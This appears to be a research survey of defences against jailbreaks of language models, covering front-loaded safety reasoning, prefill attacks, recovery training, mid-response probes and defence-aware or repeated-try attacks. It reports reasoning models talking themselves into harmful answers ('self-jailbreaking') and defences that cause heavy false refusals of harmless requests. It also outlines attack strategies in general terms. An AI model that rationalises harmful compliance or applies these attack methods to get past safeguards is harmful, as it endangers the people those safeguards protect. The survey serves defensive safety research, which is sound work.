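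SafeToken is much weaker against jailbreaks than against plain requests. Yang and colleagues suggest that strong jailbreaks act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. SafeToken helps a model refuse when it already recognises a request as harmful, so it can do little if the jailbreak has prevented that recognition. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, refusal strength should already be low before the first generated token in the cases where SafeToken fails. In the same tests, between 5.5% and 15.1% of WildJailbreak prompts succeeded after the whole model was fine-tuned on STAR-1. Those rates are about a third to three-fifths of SafeToken's, but the fine-tuning caused more false refusals on all three models.

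A fixed opening can sharply increase false refusals, in which the model rejects harmless requests. SafePath, an earlier method, trains the model to begin its reasoning with an eight-token safety phrase. In Yang and colleagues' tests on R1-8B, it cut WildJailbreak successes to 0.8% but raised false refusals to 74.8%. Ri and colleagues inserted a similar phrase without training and found the same trade-off. On the reasoning model Phi-4, attack success fell from 47.3% to 31.9%, while false refusals rose from 38.5% to 71.9%.

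The results of SafeKey, PreSafe and SafeToken can't be ranked against each other, because the three papers report different rates of harmful answers even for the undefended R1-8B on the same StrongREJECT requests: 26.5%, 37.3% and 52.9%.

### Recognising a danger and helping anyway

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave several large reasoning models 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and divided each chain of thought into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it and choosing a response. They used Llama Guard to judge the final answers and another language model to judge whether the first stage had explicitly identified a risk. The first stage had done so in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and the figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 93.7%. They call this pattern self-jailbreak and sorted cases from five models into three categories.

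| Category | How the model justifies answering | Share of self-jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A disclaimer is enough to make the answer acceptable | 57–59% |
| Benign reframing | The user probably has an innocent purpose | 37–41% |
| Logical fallacy | Faulty reasoning about complicated conditions in the prompt | 2–5% |

The shares hardly differed between DeepSeek-R1, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it, and three sizes of Qwen3.

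The same thing happens without any jailbreak. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested plain StrongREJECT requests on nine models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that had been trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and programming. The chat models they came from had given harmful answers less than 5% of the time, but the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. For 20% to 60% of those harmful answers, the chain of thought contained a sentence that gave a reason to dismiss the danger. For instance, when asked to outline a theft of credit card data, one model supposed that the user was a security professional testing defences. Among the most common reasons were that the user's intent was innocent, that the situation was hypothetical, and that the answer might do some good.

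The models weren't ignorant of the danger. More than 85% of the self-jailbreaking responses correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, and the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe when asked directly. (Every request was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.)

Mao and colleagues' figure of 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1 is higher than Yong and Bach's range of 20–60% partly because the two papers use different definitions. Mao and colleagues include answers with a warning attached, even though the model may never have been on course to refuse. Yong and Bach look for sentences that rationalise compliance. Removing the warning category lowers DeepSeek-R1's figure to about 40%, which is within Yong and Bach's range.

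Yong and Bach tested whether rationalising sentences have an effect by taking 102 examples from one model and rewriting the sentence so that it no longer rationalised, keeping all the earlier text. The original sentences lowered an internal measure of how harmful the request seemed and raised a measure of willingness to comply, but the replacements changed neither. When the researchers artificially raised the harmfulness measure just after a rationalisation, the model refused more often.

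### Chain-of-Guardrail

If the mistake occurs midway through the reasoning, training could correct it there. Mao and colleagues propose Chain-of-Guardrail, which uses about 15,000 harmful requests. The original model responds to each request, a classifier identifies the type of self-jailbreak, and the model repairs its reasoning in one of two ways. Safety Recomposition keeps the part that identifies the risk and rewrites the analysis and the plan. Safety Backtrack keeps the flawed reasoning and adds a self-check at the end that corrects it.

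Safety Backtrack computes the training loss only on the self-check and the final answer, using the flawed reasoning as context, as STAR-S does. When the loss also covered the flawed reasoning, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.0% to 22.4%. *Self-ReSET* (2026) is a later attempt to train models to recover from unsafe reasoning.

The next table gives averages over five safety tests and four tests of science, mathematics and programming.

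| Model | Version | Harmful answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 41.7% | 81.3% |
| | SafeKey | 9.4% | 73.5% |
| | Safety Recomposition | 11.5% | 79.9% |
| | Safety Backtrack | 11.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 36.3% | 83.6% |
| | SafeKey | 8.0% | 75.2% |
| | Safety Recomposition | 8.0% | 83.2% |
| | Safety Backtrack | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original | 39.8% | 85.8% |
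| | SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0% |
| | Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 84.9% |
| | Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 83.6% |

Chain-of-Guardrail is about as safe as SafeKey on average and costs much less reasoning ability. SafeKey's loss of 8 to 11 points contradicts its designers' finding of no loss, but they tested R1 models, and here a rival group ran the comparison. Against an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt, Chain-of-Guardrail did worse, with 17% to 28% of attempts succeeding compared with 5% to 13% for SafeKey. (The published SafeKey figures for this attack and for WildJailbreak appear to be swapped. The range covers both possibilities.)

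The paper does not report how often the model refuses harmless requests. This is a serious omission because the method trains on harmful requests and teaches the model to distrust innocent explanations, even though many users really are students or security professionals.

### Missing recognition or later reversal

An early safety judgement can help a model recognise a danger it would otherwise miss, but it should do little good if the model already recognises the danger and later reverses its judgement. For plain harmful requests, there is strong evidence that models recognise the danger, since they describe it themselves. The evidence for jailbreaks is more mixed. Around a fifth of the unsafe cases that Mao and colleagues analysed contained no sign of recognition, and SafeToken's failures may be of the same sort.

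But a model can reverse itself in its text without changing its decision. Ri and colleagues studied four reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters. They trained a probe to predict whether the model would finally refuse, using its internal activations at the first token of the chain of thought. Given one prompt that ended in a refusal and one that didn't, the probe rated the first as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The first word alone was almost no help in predicting refusal.

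The researchers also looked for places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Only 15% to 34% of the chains of thought contained such a switch. They cut the reasoning just before and just after each switch and generated 100 final answers from each version. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. In about three-quarters of cases, at least 95% of the answers generated from just before the switch already went the same way. A model that writes "but perhaps the user is a researcher" may therefore be justifying an answer it was going to give anyway.

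This doesn't refute Yong and Bach, whose experiment used a different model and measured internal signals rather than final answers. Some switches did have a significant effect, and these nearly always pushed the answer in the direction the text suggested. Being able to predict a decision also doesn't prove that it came before the reasoning. If a model's reasoning reliably led it to comply with a certain kind of request that it would otherwise have refused, a probe could learn to predict that from the start.

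Turning the reasoning off tests more directly whether later reasoning overturns refusals that the model would otherwise have given. If it does, turning it off should prevent most harmful answers. This happened with the R1 models in Chen and colleagues' tests, where successful jailbreaks on WildJailbreak fell by 62% to 78%. For three sizes of Qwen3, Mao and colleagues found a reduction of only 9% to 26%, although self-jailbreak was the main pattern in these models' unsafe reasoning. Most of the prompts that succeeded against Qwen3 would apparently have worked without any reasoning.

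Even the R1 models may not need a long chain of thought to comply with a harmful request. When Chen and colleagues limited its length, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32, barely enough for a sentence or two, and fell sharply only when almost no reasoning was left. On the plain StrongREJECT requests, the success rate declined more steadily, so later reasoning probably contributes more to harmful compliance there.

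The best evidence for a late reversal comes from *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025). They trained a probe to detect refusal and found that in some models, including R1-7B and R1-8B, its score stayed high throughout the reasoning and collapsed at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4 and a reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. The late collapse conflicts with the collapse at the first token that Yang and colleagues report in the same R1 models. The probe's training data may explain the difference. Its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of ordinary answers from harmless conversations, so a high score might partly reflect a harmful subject rather than a tendency to refuse.

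Together, the results suggest that many failures that look like late reversals were already likely when the reasoning began. The models had identified the danger, but that didn't control what they wrote. This explains how a single token such as "Safety" can prevent so many harmful answers from a model that has already identified the request as harmful, and it makes early intervention more promising than the self-jailbreak figures imply. The results are less encouraging for definitions. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models in the POSD test, identified a risk in more than nine out of ten of its failures on WildJailbreak, so a definition of "steal" would usually point out something it had already identified. An opening that commits the model to a decision seems more useful, but it has so far come with many more false refusals.

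## Whether early safety text protects the rest of the response

Most of the defences so far assume that the model, or software under the operator's control, writes the opening. If an attacker writes it instead, the definitions, stated intention or verdict may never appear, and the model has to continue a response that is already harmful. A jailbreak prompt can cause the same problem by getting the model to write a harmful opening itself. Safety then depends on whether the model, or a later check, can stop the response partway through.

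### Who may write the opening

Anthropic once encouraged developers to prefill Claude's responses, but its interface has rejected prefills since the Claude 4.6 models. According to *Model Migration Guide*, written for developers moving to newer Claude models, the usual replacement is a setting that fixes the output format. The restriction also applies to Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes for a toolkit for building AI agents. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a June 2026 post on a Google developer forum, a user quotes the error message that the conversation must end with a user message.

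This stops both attackers and outside defenders from choosing how a response begins. A company that uses these models through the interface can't use Prefix Guidance or D-STT, which force the first tokens. It can still use POSD or Intention Analysis, which only add instructions to the prompt.

### Refusals after a harmful start

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly refusals disappear. They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length. They then prefilled other models' responses with the start of these answers, let each model write 50 more tokens and searched for stock refusal phrases.

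Without a prefill, the models refused nearly all AdvBench requests. A harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut the refusal rate to below 10% in the open models shown, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. The rate fell more slowly for Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens and dropped to between 0% and 15% as the prefills grew towards 2,500 tokens.

These figures overstate the harm somewhat, because they count a model as failing if it stops helping without using a stock refusal phrase. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the responses instead, and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 42.1% of the time after 5 prefilled tokens and 57.0% after 40. The first few tokens had most of the effect. A longer prefill isn't always worse. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 81.5% of the time with 10 prefilled tokens and 68.5%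 with 40.

Fang and colleagues also provide the clearest test of a defence that acts only on the opening. Against five kinds of jailbreak prompt, SafeDecoding kept attack success on Llama 3 8B at or below 0.7%. When the response was prefilled with 20 harmful tokens, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time, no better than the 78.8% without a defence. SafeDecoding changes only the first two generated tokens, and its expert model learned from refusals that start at the beginning of a response. None of these papers runs the same test on definitions or stated intentions. With POSD, the safety instructions would still be in the prompt, but the prefilled text would replace the definitions.

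### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on responses that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. They constructed these examples from 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal:

1. Half the time, the training example contains only the request and the refusal.
2. Otherwise, the software picks a random number k from 1 to 100 and puts the first k tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal.
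3. The model learns to predict the refusal but not the harmful tokens, which serve only as context.
4. To preserve its ordinary behaviour, the model also trains on its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

The loss is

L = 0.2 × [−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + 0.8 × [−log P(y′ | x′)]

where x is a harmful request, h the harmful answer, r the refusal, and x′ and y′ a harmless request and its answer.

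| Prefilled harmful tokens | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training also helped when an attacker could only change the prompt. An automatic search attack on AdvBench succeeded 19.0% of the time, down from 65.6%. The model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

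All these prefills were shorter than the 100 tokens covered by the training. Zhang and colleagues tested a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B with 500-token prefills, and it refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set. The original model refused almost none, so the training carries over to longer prefills, but much less reliably. The training is also easy to undo. After 50 further training steps on ordinary instructions, the refusal rate with 100 prefilled tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

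### Training the switch at every position

Qi and colleagues' examples each contain at most one switch from harm to refusal. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, argue that this is too few. Their method, DeRTa, keeps the recovery examples and adds a second objective that raises the probability of the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer:

L = −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

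A harmful answer of 300 tokens therefore gives the model 300 chances to learn the switch. As in recovery training, the model never learns to write the harmful tokens.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B with each part separately and judged the responses by hand. The table shows the average success rate of six attacks and the rate for one attack in which the harm appears only partway through a coding task.

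| Safety training | Six attacks, average | Harm emerges partway |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 70.6% | 86.0% |
| With recovery examples | 47.3% | 88.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| Both (DeRTa) | 8.8% | 21.5% |

Recovery examples did nothing against the attack whose harm emerges late, but training the model to switch to a refusal at every position prevented most of that attack's successes. A late refusal is little use if the model has already given dangerous instructions, so Yuan and colleagues also counted every response that contained any harmful step. This raised the average only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so the model usually refused before reaching the harmful details.

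False refusals on XSTest rose from 18.8% with ordinary safety training to 64.0% with DeRTa. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered the rate to 18.0% but raised average attack success to 13.2%. Yuan and colleagues measured the drop in false refusals on the rest of XSTest, so it may be smaller for other harmless requests that sound dangerous. The average score for mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness barely changed.

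### Making the model judge again

Any-Depth Alignment uses the chat format and doesn't change the model's parameters. Before each response, the software inserts an assistant header, which consists of a few special tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests just after this header. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful response often makes the model refuse.

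The simpler version of their defence works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the response so far.
2. It adds the assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens.
3. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the response.
4. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original response.

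The second version doesn't wait for the model to write anything. A probe reads the model's internal numbers, h, at one of the inserted header tokens and calculates

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w and b are values learned from examples. If the probability is high enough, the software stops the response.

In validation tests, these probes were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. Probes that read the last ordinary token did consistently worse. The signal at the header also became clearer as the response grew. Immediately after the prompt, harmful and harmless cases overlapped, which puts any defence that relies only on the opening at a disadvantage.

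The next table compares several defences on Gemma 2 9B. The refusal rates are ranges over four test sets, and attack success is the average for four kinds of jailbreak prompt on AdvBench.

| Defence | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | Attack success, jailbreak prompts | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 62.5% | 12.8% |
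| Asking the model if its response is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Granite Guardian, a separate classifier | 95.6–99.6% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Header, then new text | 79.2–93.6% | 19.5% | 6.2% |
| Header, then probe | 99.7–100% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The false-refusal rates for the last four defences appear to count only the checks' false alarms. A check can't reverse the model's own refusals, so users would still encounter the original model's 14.0% false-refusal rate. The probe adds very few refusals to these, a better result than almost any opening-based defence has achieved.

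The header works less well when the model has to write the refusal itself, and the results depend on the model's earlier safety training. Jailbreak prompts succeeded 7.5% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B but 60.0% on Ministral 8B. The probe reduced both rates to 2.0%. Averaged over five models, 2.5% of the attacks on AdvBench and 5.2% on JailbreakBench succeeded with the probe.

These figures warrant caution for two reasons. First, a fine-tuned GPT model wrote the harmful examples used to train the probe, and Zhang and colleagues also used such a model for the test prefills, so the probe could have learned something about that model's style. The probe also succeeded against jailbreak prompts, where each tested model wrote its own response, which suggests that style is not the whole explanation. Second, an attack in the prompt tests counts as blocked if any check raises an alarm, however late.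 A response stopped after several hundred tokens might already have given the attacker what they wanted.

Each check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, whatever the length of the response, because the software reuses calculations that the model has already made. A separate classifier needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to read a 10,000-token response. Generating new text at each check takes more computation than using the probe. Writing 20 tokens per check increases the number of generated tokens by up to 20% with a check every 100 tokens, and by up to 80% with one every 25, the interval used in the tests with jailbreak prompts.

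Later training can also weaken the probe. One automatic prompt attack's success rate rose from 2% to 34% after 100 steps of training on ordinary instructions, and to 42% after 200. But even after 1,000 steps, the probe still caught more than 99% of the 100-token prefills on Gemma 2.

Zhang and colleagues could not read Claude Sonnet 4's internal numbers, so they triggered a new header by adding an extra assistant turn after the harmful prefill. This restored refusals to at least 90% on all four test sets. Newer Claude models reject requests that end with an assistant turn, but this rule may have a similar effect. When a conversation ends with text attributed to Claude, Agno's software adds a user message, so Claude has to begin a new turn instead of continuing the old one. That should give it another chance to refuse, but this is a guess because Zhang and colleagues tested only the older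 model.

### Choosing a defence for each request

SafeThinker combines an early judgement with a recovery-trained model. A small classifier reads the original model's internal numbers and sorts requests into three groups. Those it confidently considers harmful receive a fixed refusal. A copy of the model, trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery method, answers those it confidently considers safe. For uncertain requests, the software compares the two models' next-token probabilities, p and p′, at every step:

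similarity = (p · p′) / (‖p‖ × ‖p′‖)

Suppose the original model gives "Next" a probability of 0.9 and "I" 0.1, while the recovery-trained copy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The similarity is 0.18/0.82, or 0.22, whereas identical predictions would give 1. If the similarity is below a threshold, the copy alone chooses the token. Otherwise, the software mixes the two sets of probabilities. The software can therefore intervene at any point in the response, unlike SafeDecoding.

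Fang and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the highest success rate among five kinds of jailbreak prompt.

| Version | 10 prefilled tokens | 20 prefilled tokens | 40 prefilled tokens | Jailbreak prompts, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 23.0% |
| Recovery-trained copy only | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| Comparison at every step only | 5.8% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 0.2% |
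| Full SafeThinker | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

The recovery-trained copy worked best against prefills when used alone. The classifier often labelled prefilled attacks as safe or uncertain, and in uncertain cases the original model still influenced the response. The full system did better against jailbreak prompts, so the early judgement and the comparison are useful mainly when the attacker does not control the opening.

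SafeThinker lowered Llama 3's MT-Bench score from 6.56 to 6.39, while SafeDecoding lowered it to 5.80. SafeThinker also left the model's arithmetic score almost unchanged. Fang and colleagues report little extra delay, but running the second model takes extra memory. Their tests of usefulness cover conversation, arithmetic and database queries, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Checking before and during the response

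Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, measured separately how much an early verdict and later verdicts contribute. They trained a model to answer two short questions with "harmful" or "harmless", one about the user's request and the other about the response so far. The software asks the first question before the response begins and refuses if "harmful" is the more probable answer. Otherwise the model writes

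k = 32 × P("harmless")

tokens before the software asks the second question. If the model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95, it writes about 30 tokens, but at 0.55 it writes only about 18. The software repeats the check until the response ends or the model judges it harmful.

Jiang and Pan did not test prefills. In their scenario, an attacker uses a company's fine-tuning service to train the model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and then sends it harmful requests. Some requests are plain and others use disguises that the defender's training did not include. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

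| Checks | Plain requests | Disguise 1 | Disguise 2 | Disguise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the response only | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| During the response only | 25.1% | 10.4% | 32.8% | 26.6% |
| Both | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 4.1% |

The early verdict provided nearly all the protection here, although Zhang and colleagues found that harm becomes easier to detect later. The two papers count successes differently, which may explain part of the difference. When MetaDefense stops a response, it leaves the existing text in place, and the judge may count that text as harmful. Zhang and colleagues count stopping a response as a successful defence. The disguised prompts also contained the original harmful request, so the model had enough information to recognise it at the start.

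An early verdict also saved time on harmful requests, because the software usually refused before the model wrote anything. These requests took 0.56 seconds on average, compared with 4.77 seconds for a model with ordinary safety training. Arithmetic problems took about the same time with either model. The early check wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of harmless requests, but the harmless requests tested were arithmetic problems, news articles and film reviews, which rarely sound dangerous.

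Like SAID's multiple summaries, repeated checks create more opportunities for false alarms. If the checks were independent, running one every 25 tokens with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time would stop 3.9% of harmless 1,000-token responses (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). Checks on the same response are not independent, so the total would probably be lower, but a false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one check can still be too high for dozens.

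When the defender controls the opening, repeated checks therefore supplement front-loading. Only an early judgement can stop a response before the user sees any of it, while later checks can catch harm that the request concealed. When an attacker controls the opening, front-loading offers little protection, so recovery training or later checks have to replace it. Operators who run the model on their own servers can use both. Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves can remove any external check, which leaves only the recovery training, and they can undo that with further training.

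## Tests by attackers who know the defence

An attacker who can only write prompts may still know that the model will begin by defining the key words or stating the user's intent, and may look for a jailbreak that works anyway. Most published success rates for front-loading defences come from fixed attacks, which aren't adapted to the defence. In a defence-aware test, the testers use what they know about the defence to choose or adapt their attacks.

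Tests with fixed attacks tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. Designers usually find these attacks by trial and error on an undefended model, so almost any change to the prompt or the decoding can make them fail, even if the model is no better at recognising harm. Averaging results across attacks overstates the defence further, because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

### A forbidden word

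In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) replaced harmfulness with an unambiguous rule that a response is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". They trained three small models to avoid the word and tested them on 285 questions designed to elicit it.

Before training, the models avoided the word 11% to 15% of the time. Preference training raised this rate to 100%, but a standard automatic attack cut it to almost nothing. Further training on examples of that attack restored the rate to 100%, even against new examples of it. When the researchers ran the attack again on the retrained models, the rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%.

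They also tried three defences that act on the prompt. The table shows how often the three models avoided the word, as a range.

| Defence | Ordinary questions | Standard attack | Defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Add examples of refusals | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| Block statistically unusual text | 100% | 100% | 0–24.2% |

The examples of refusals are the closest of the three to front-loading, since they show the model how to begin its response. Only checking the finished output for the word "purple" withstood the attacks. That check detects the word perfectly, but nobody has an equally exact test for harmful content. The attackers also had full access to the models, unlike users of a commercial chatbot.

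In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The most relevant defence here is RPO, which adds an automatically optimised safety text to the prompt. Two kinds of attack beat it 96% and 98% of the time. POSD and Intention Analysis also depend on added instructions, but they make the model write an analysis as well.

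Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so the results show that the defences can fail, but not how much computing power that takes. On a subset of the tests, an automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. None of the 12 defences worked by opening the response with safety analysis.

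### The risk behind each first token

A defence-aware test can use existing attacks. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (October 2026), Zhou and Wang used nine against a defence that changes only the first token of the response.

They began by measuring how much depends on that token. For each prompt, they took the model's 100 most probable first tokens, forced the response to begin with each in turn, and let the model finish it 100 times. A judge model then decided how many of the responses were harmful. If h(v) is the share that were harmful after token v, and π(v) is the probability that the model chooses v, the overall risk is

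R = Σ π(v) × h(v)

Suppose the token "I" has a probability of 0.9 and leads to harm 2% of the time, while "Sure" has a probability of 0.1 and leads to harm 80% of the time. The overall risk is 0.018 + 0.08, or 9.8%, and most of it comes from the less likely token. An ordinary test would usually sample "I" and record a safe response.

Zhou and Wang did this for the 100 JailbreakBench requests, both plain and under each attack, on Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B. With plain requests, the most probable first token often produced no harmful responses, but in 34% to 68% of those cases, depending on the model, at least one of the other 99 tokens led to harm at least half the time. These tokens were mostly improbable. For plain requests to Gemma 4, the overall risk was 3.5%, compared with an average of 14.2% when all 100 tokens counted equally. The harmful ones matter more when an attack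 or random sampling makes one of them the opening.

### Rerouting the first token

The defence lowers the score of each first token according to its measured risk:

new score(v) = score(v) − 32 × h(v)

If "Sure" has a score of 10 and a risk of 0.9, its new score is −18.8. If "I" has a score of 4 and a risk of 0.1, its new score is 0.8, so the model will almost certainly begin with "I". But if both tokens had a risk of 0.9, both scores would fall by 28.8 and the model would still favour "Sure", so rerouting can help only if the model has a safer opening available.

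The next table shows the risk from the strongest of the nine attacks on each request. Zhou and Wang picked the strongest attack separately before and after rerouting. The second column gives the share of the 100 first tokens that led to harm at least half the time under the strongest attack before rerouting.

| Model | Risky first tokens | Risk before rerouting | Risk after rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
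| Gemma 3 12B | 92.9% | 97.7% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.9% | 88.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 40.2% | 43.9% | 5.8% |

Rerouting worked well on Qwen3.8, which still had many safe openings, and poorly on Gemma 3, which had few. Against the strongest attack on each request, it removed less than a tenth of the risk on Gemma 3. An average over the nine attacks would have hidden this weakness, because by that measure rerouting halved the risk, from 46.8% to 23.4%.

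The risk of a given first token also depends on the prompt. On Gemma 3, the most probable first token led to harm at least half the time for 416 of the 900 attacked prompts. In 38% of these cases, the same token was less risky after the plain request, without the attack. In another 43%, it was not among the 100 most probable tokens after the plain request. This could be a problem for D-STT, which draws its first token from a fixed set of refusal openings whatever the prompt, but Zhou and Wang did not test D-STT.

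They conclude that the first token helps predict how the whole response will turn out but doesn't determine it. The Gemma 3 results strongly support this, since under the strongest attacks nearly every available opening usually led to a harmful response. The experiment can't show whether a paragraph of definitions or a written verdict would do better, because the model wrote everything after the first token as usual.

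### Choosing attacks with the defence in mind

Zhou and Wang then compared two ways of choosing from the nine attacks. Ordinary selection takes the attack with the highest risk before rerouting, and defence-aware selection takes the one with the highest risk after rerouting. They chose separately for each request and used different samples of responses to choose the attack, set up the defence and measure the result.

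| Model | Selection | Risk before rerouting | Risk after rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary | 97.1% | 56.5% |
| | Defence-aware | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Ordinary | 88.2% | 47.8% |
| | Defence-aware | 73.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Ordinary | 43.5% | 3.7% |
| | Defence-aware | 21.8% | 4.4% |

On Gemma 3, a tester who chose attacks by trying them on the undefended model would report a remaining risk of 57%, although the same nine attacks could achieve 87%. On Qwen3.8, it made little difference which model was used to choose the attacks, and using the undefended model did slightly better when there were fewer samples to choose from.

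Much of the difference on Gemma 3 comes from ties. The two methods chose entirely different attacks in only 14.1% of trials, so those trials account for at most 14 of the 30 percentage points. In the other trials that contributed to the gap, several attacks must have tied for first place on the undefended model, and the ordinary result averaged over them. When several attacks succeed almost every time without the defence, testing on the undefended model can't show which of them will still work against the defence.

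Zhou and Wang also used their measurements to develop a new attack. Before rerouting, the risk on Gemma 4 was 79.5% with the new attack, compared with 62.8% for the best single existing attack. After rerouting, the two were nearly equal, at 39.7% and 39.6%.

The percentages depend on the judge, Qwen3.8, which was also one of the three models under test. It counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even a vague or incorrect one, so the rates are probably higher than a stricter definition of harm would give. Zhou and Wang did not measure how rerouting affects harmless requests. They present it as a way to diagnose a model, not as a practical defence. The computation alone would make it impractical as a defence, because estimating the risk of 100 tokens from 16 responses each means generating 1,600 responses before the model can answer.

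### Fluent prompts against input defences

A defence can also fail against attackers who know nothing about it, if their attacks differ from those its designers had in mind. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, tested six defences that alter or screen the user's input. Their designers had mostly worked with automatic attacks that leave odd strings of text in the prompt. The audit instead used 100 prompts in fluent, ordinary language, most from public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

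Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. With each of the five defences for single prompts, the average was between 10.7% and 16.0%. A filter for statistically unusual text flagged nothing in 3,000 tests. The choice of model mattered far more. With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Granite 4.1 complied with 56.

In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. Pratap and colleagues take this as evidence that defences can make models less safe, but the audit is stronger evidence that these defences did little. Differences between runs are a likelier explanation for the increases, because five of the 11 involve methods designed to block prompts, not to change how the model answers them. The largest increase was from 24% to 38%, on Phi-4 with a defence that randomly alters characters.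 An increase that large would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but it is less surprising among 30.

The sixth defence monitors whole conversations. Attackers who spread a request over four turns succeeded 42.1% of the time. The monitor flagged only 12.1% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.1% of the other conversations. A version of DeepSeek-R1 that had refused every single-turn attack complied with 75.7% of the multi-turn ones.

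The audit excluded defences based on system prompts, so it did not test POSD or anything like it. But it shows why POSD's single test, against its designers' own attack, is little evidence of how POSD would perform against other attacks.

### Repeated tries

An attacker can also send the same request many times. If each try has an independent chance p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in N tries is

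P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a defence fails on 2% of tries (p = 0.02) and an attacker makes 50 independent tries (N = 50), the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of succeeding on each try. If the chances vary but still average 2%, 50 independent tries would succeed on fewer than 64% of the requests. For example, if a tenth of the requests each had a 20% chance and the rest had none, 50 tries would succeed on only about 10% of them. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some real requests succeeded on nearly every try, others rarely did, and many never succeeded in 100 tries.

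Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. If an attack has succeeded on a share Sₙ of the requests after n tries each, their estimate for a larger number N is

S_N = 1 − (1 − Sₙ) × (n / N)^α

where α describes how the chances vary between requests. With 60% success after 100 tries and α = 0.3, for example, the estimate for 1,000 tries is 80%. On 159 HarmBench requests, estimates from 100 tries differed from the measured results at 1,000 by 1.7 percentage points on average. The method is less reliable where requests fall into sharply different groups, as *Depth, Not Breadth* found when it tried to fit the same kind of curve.

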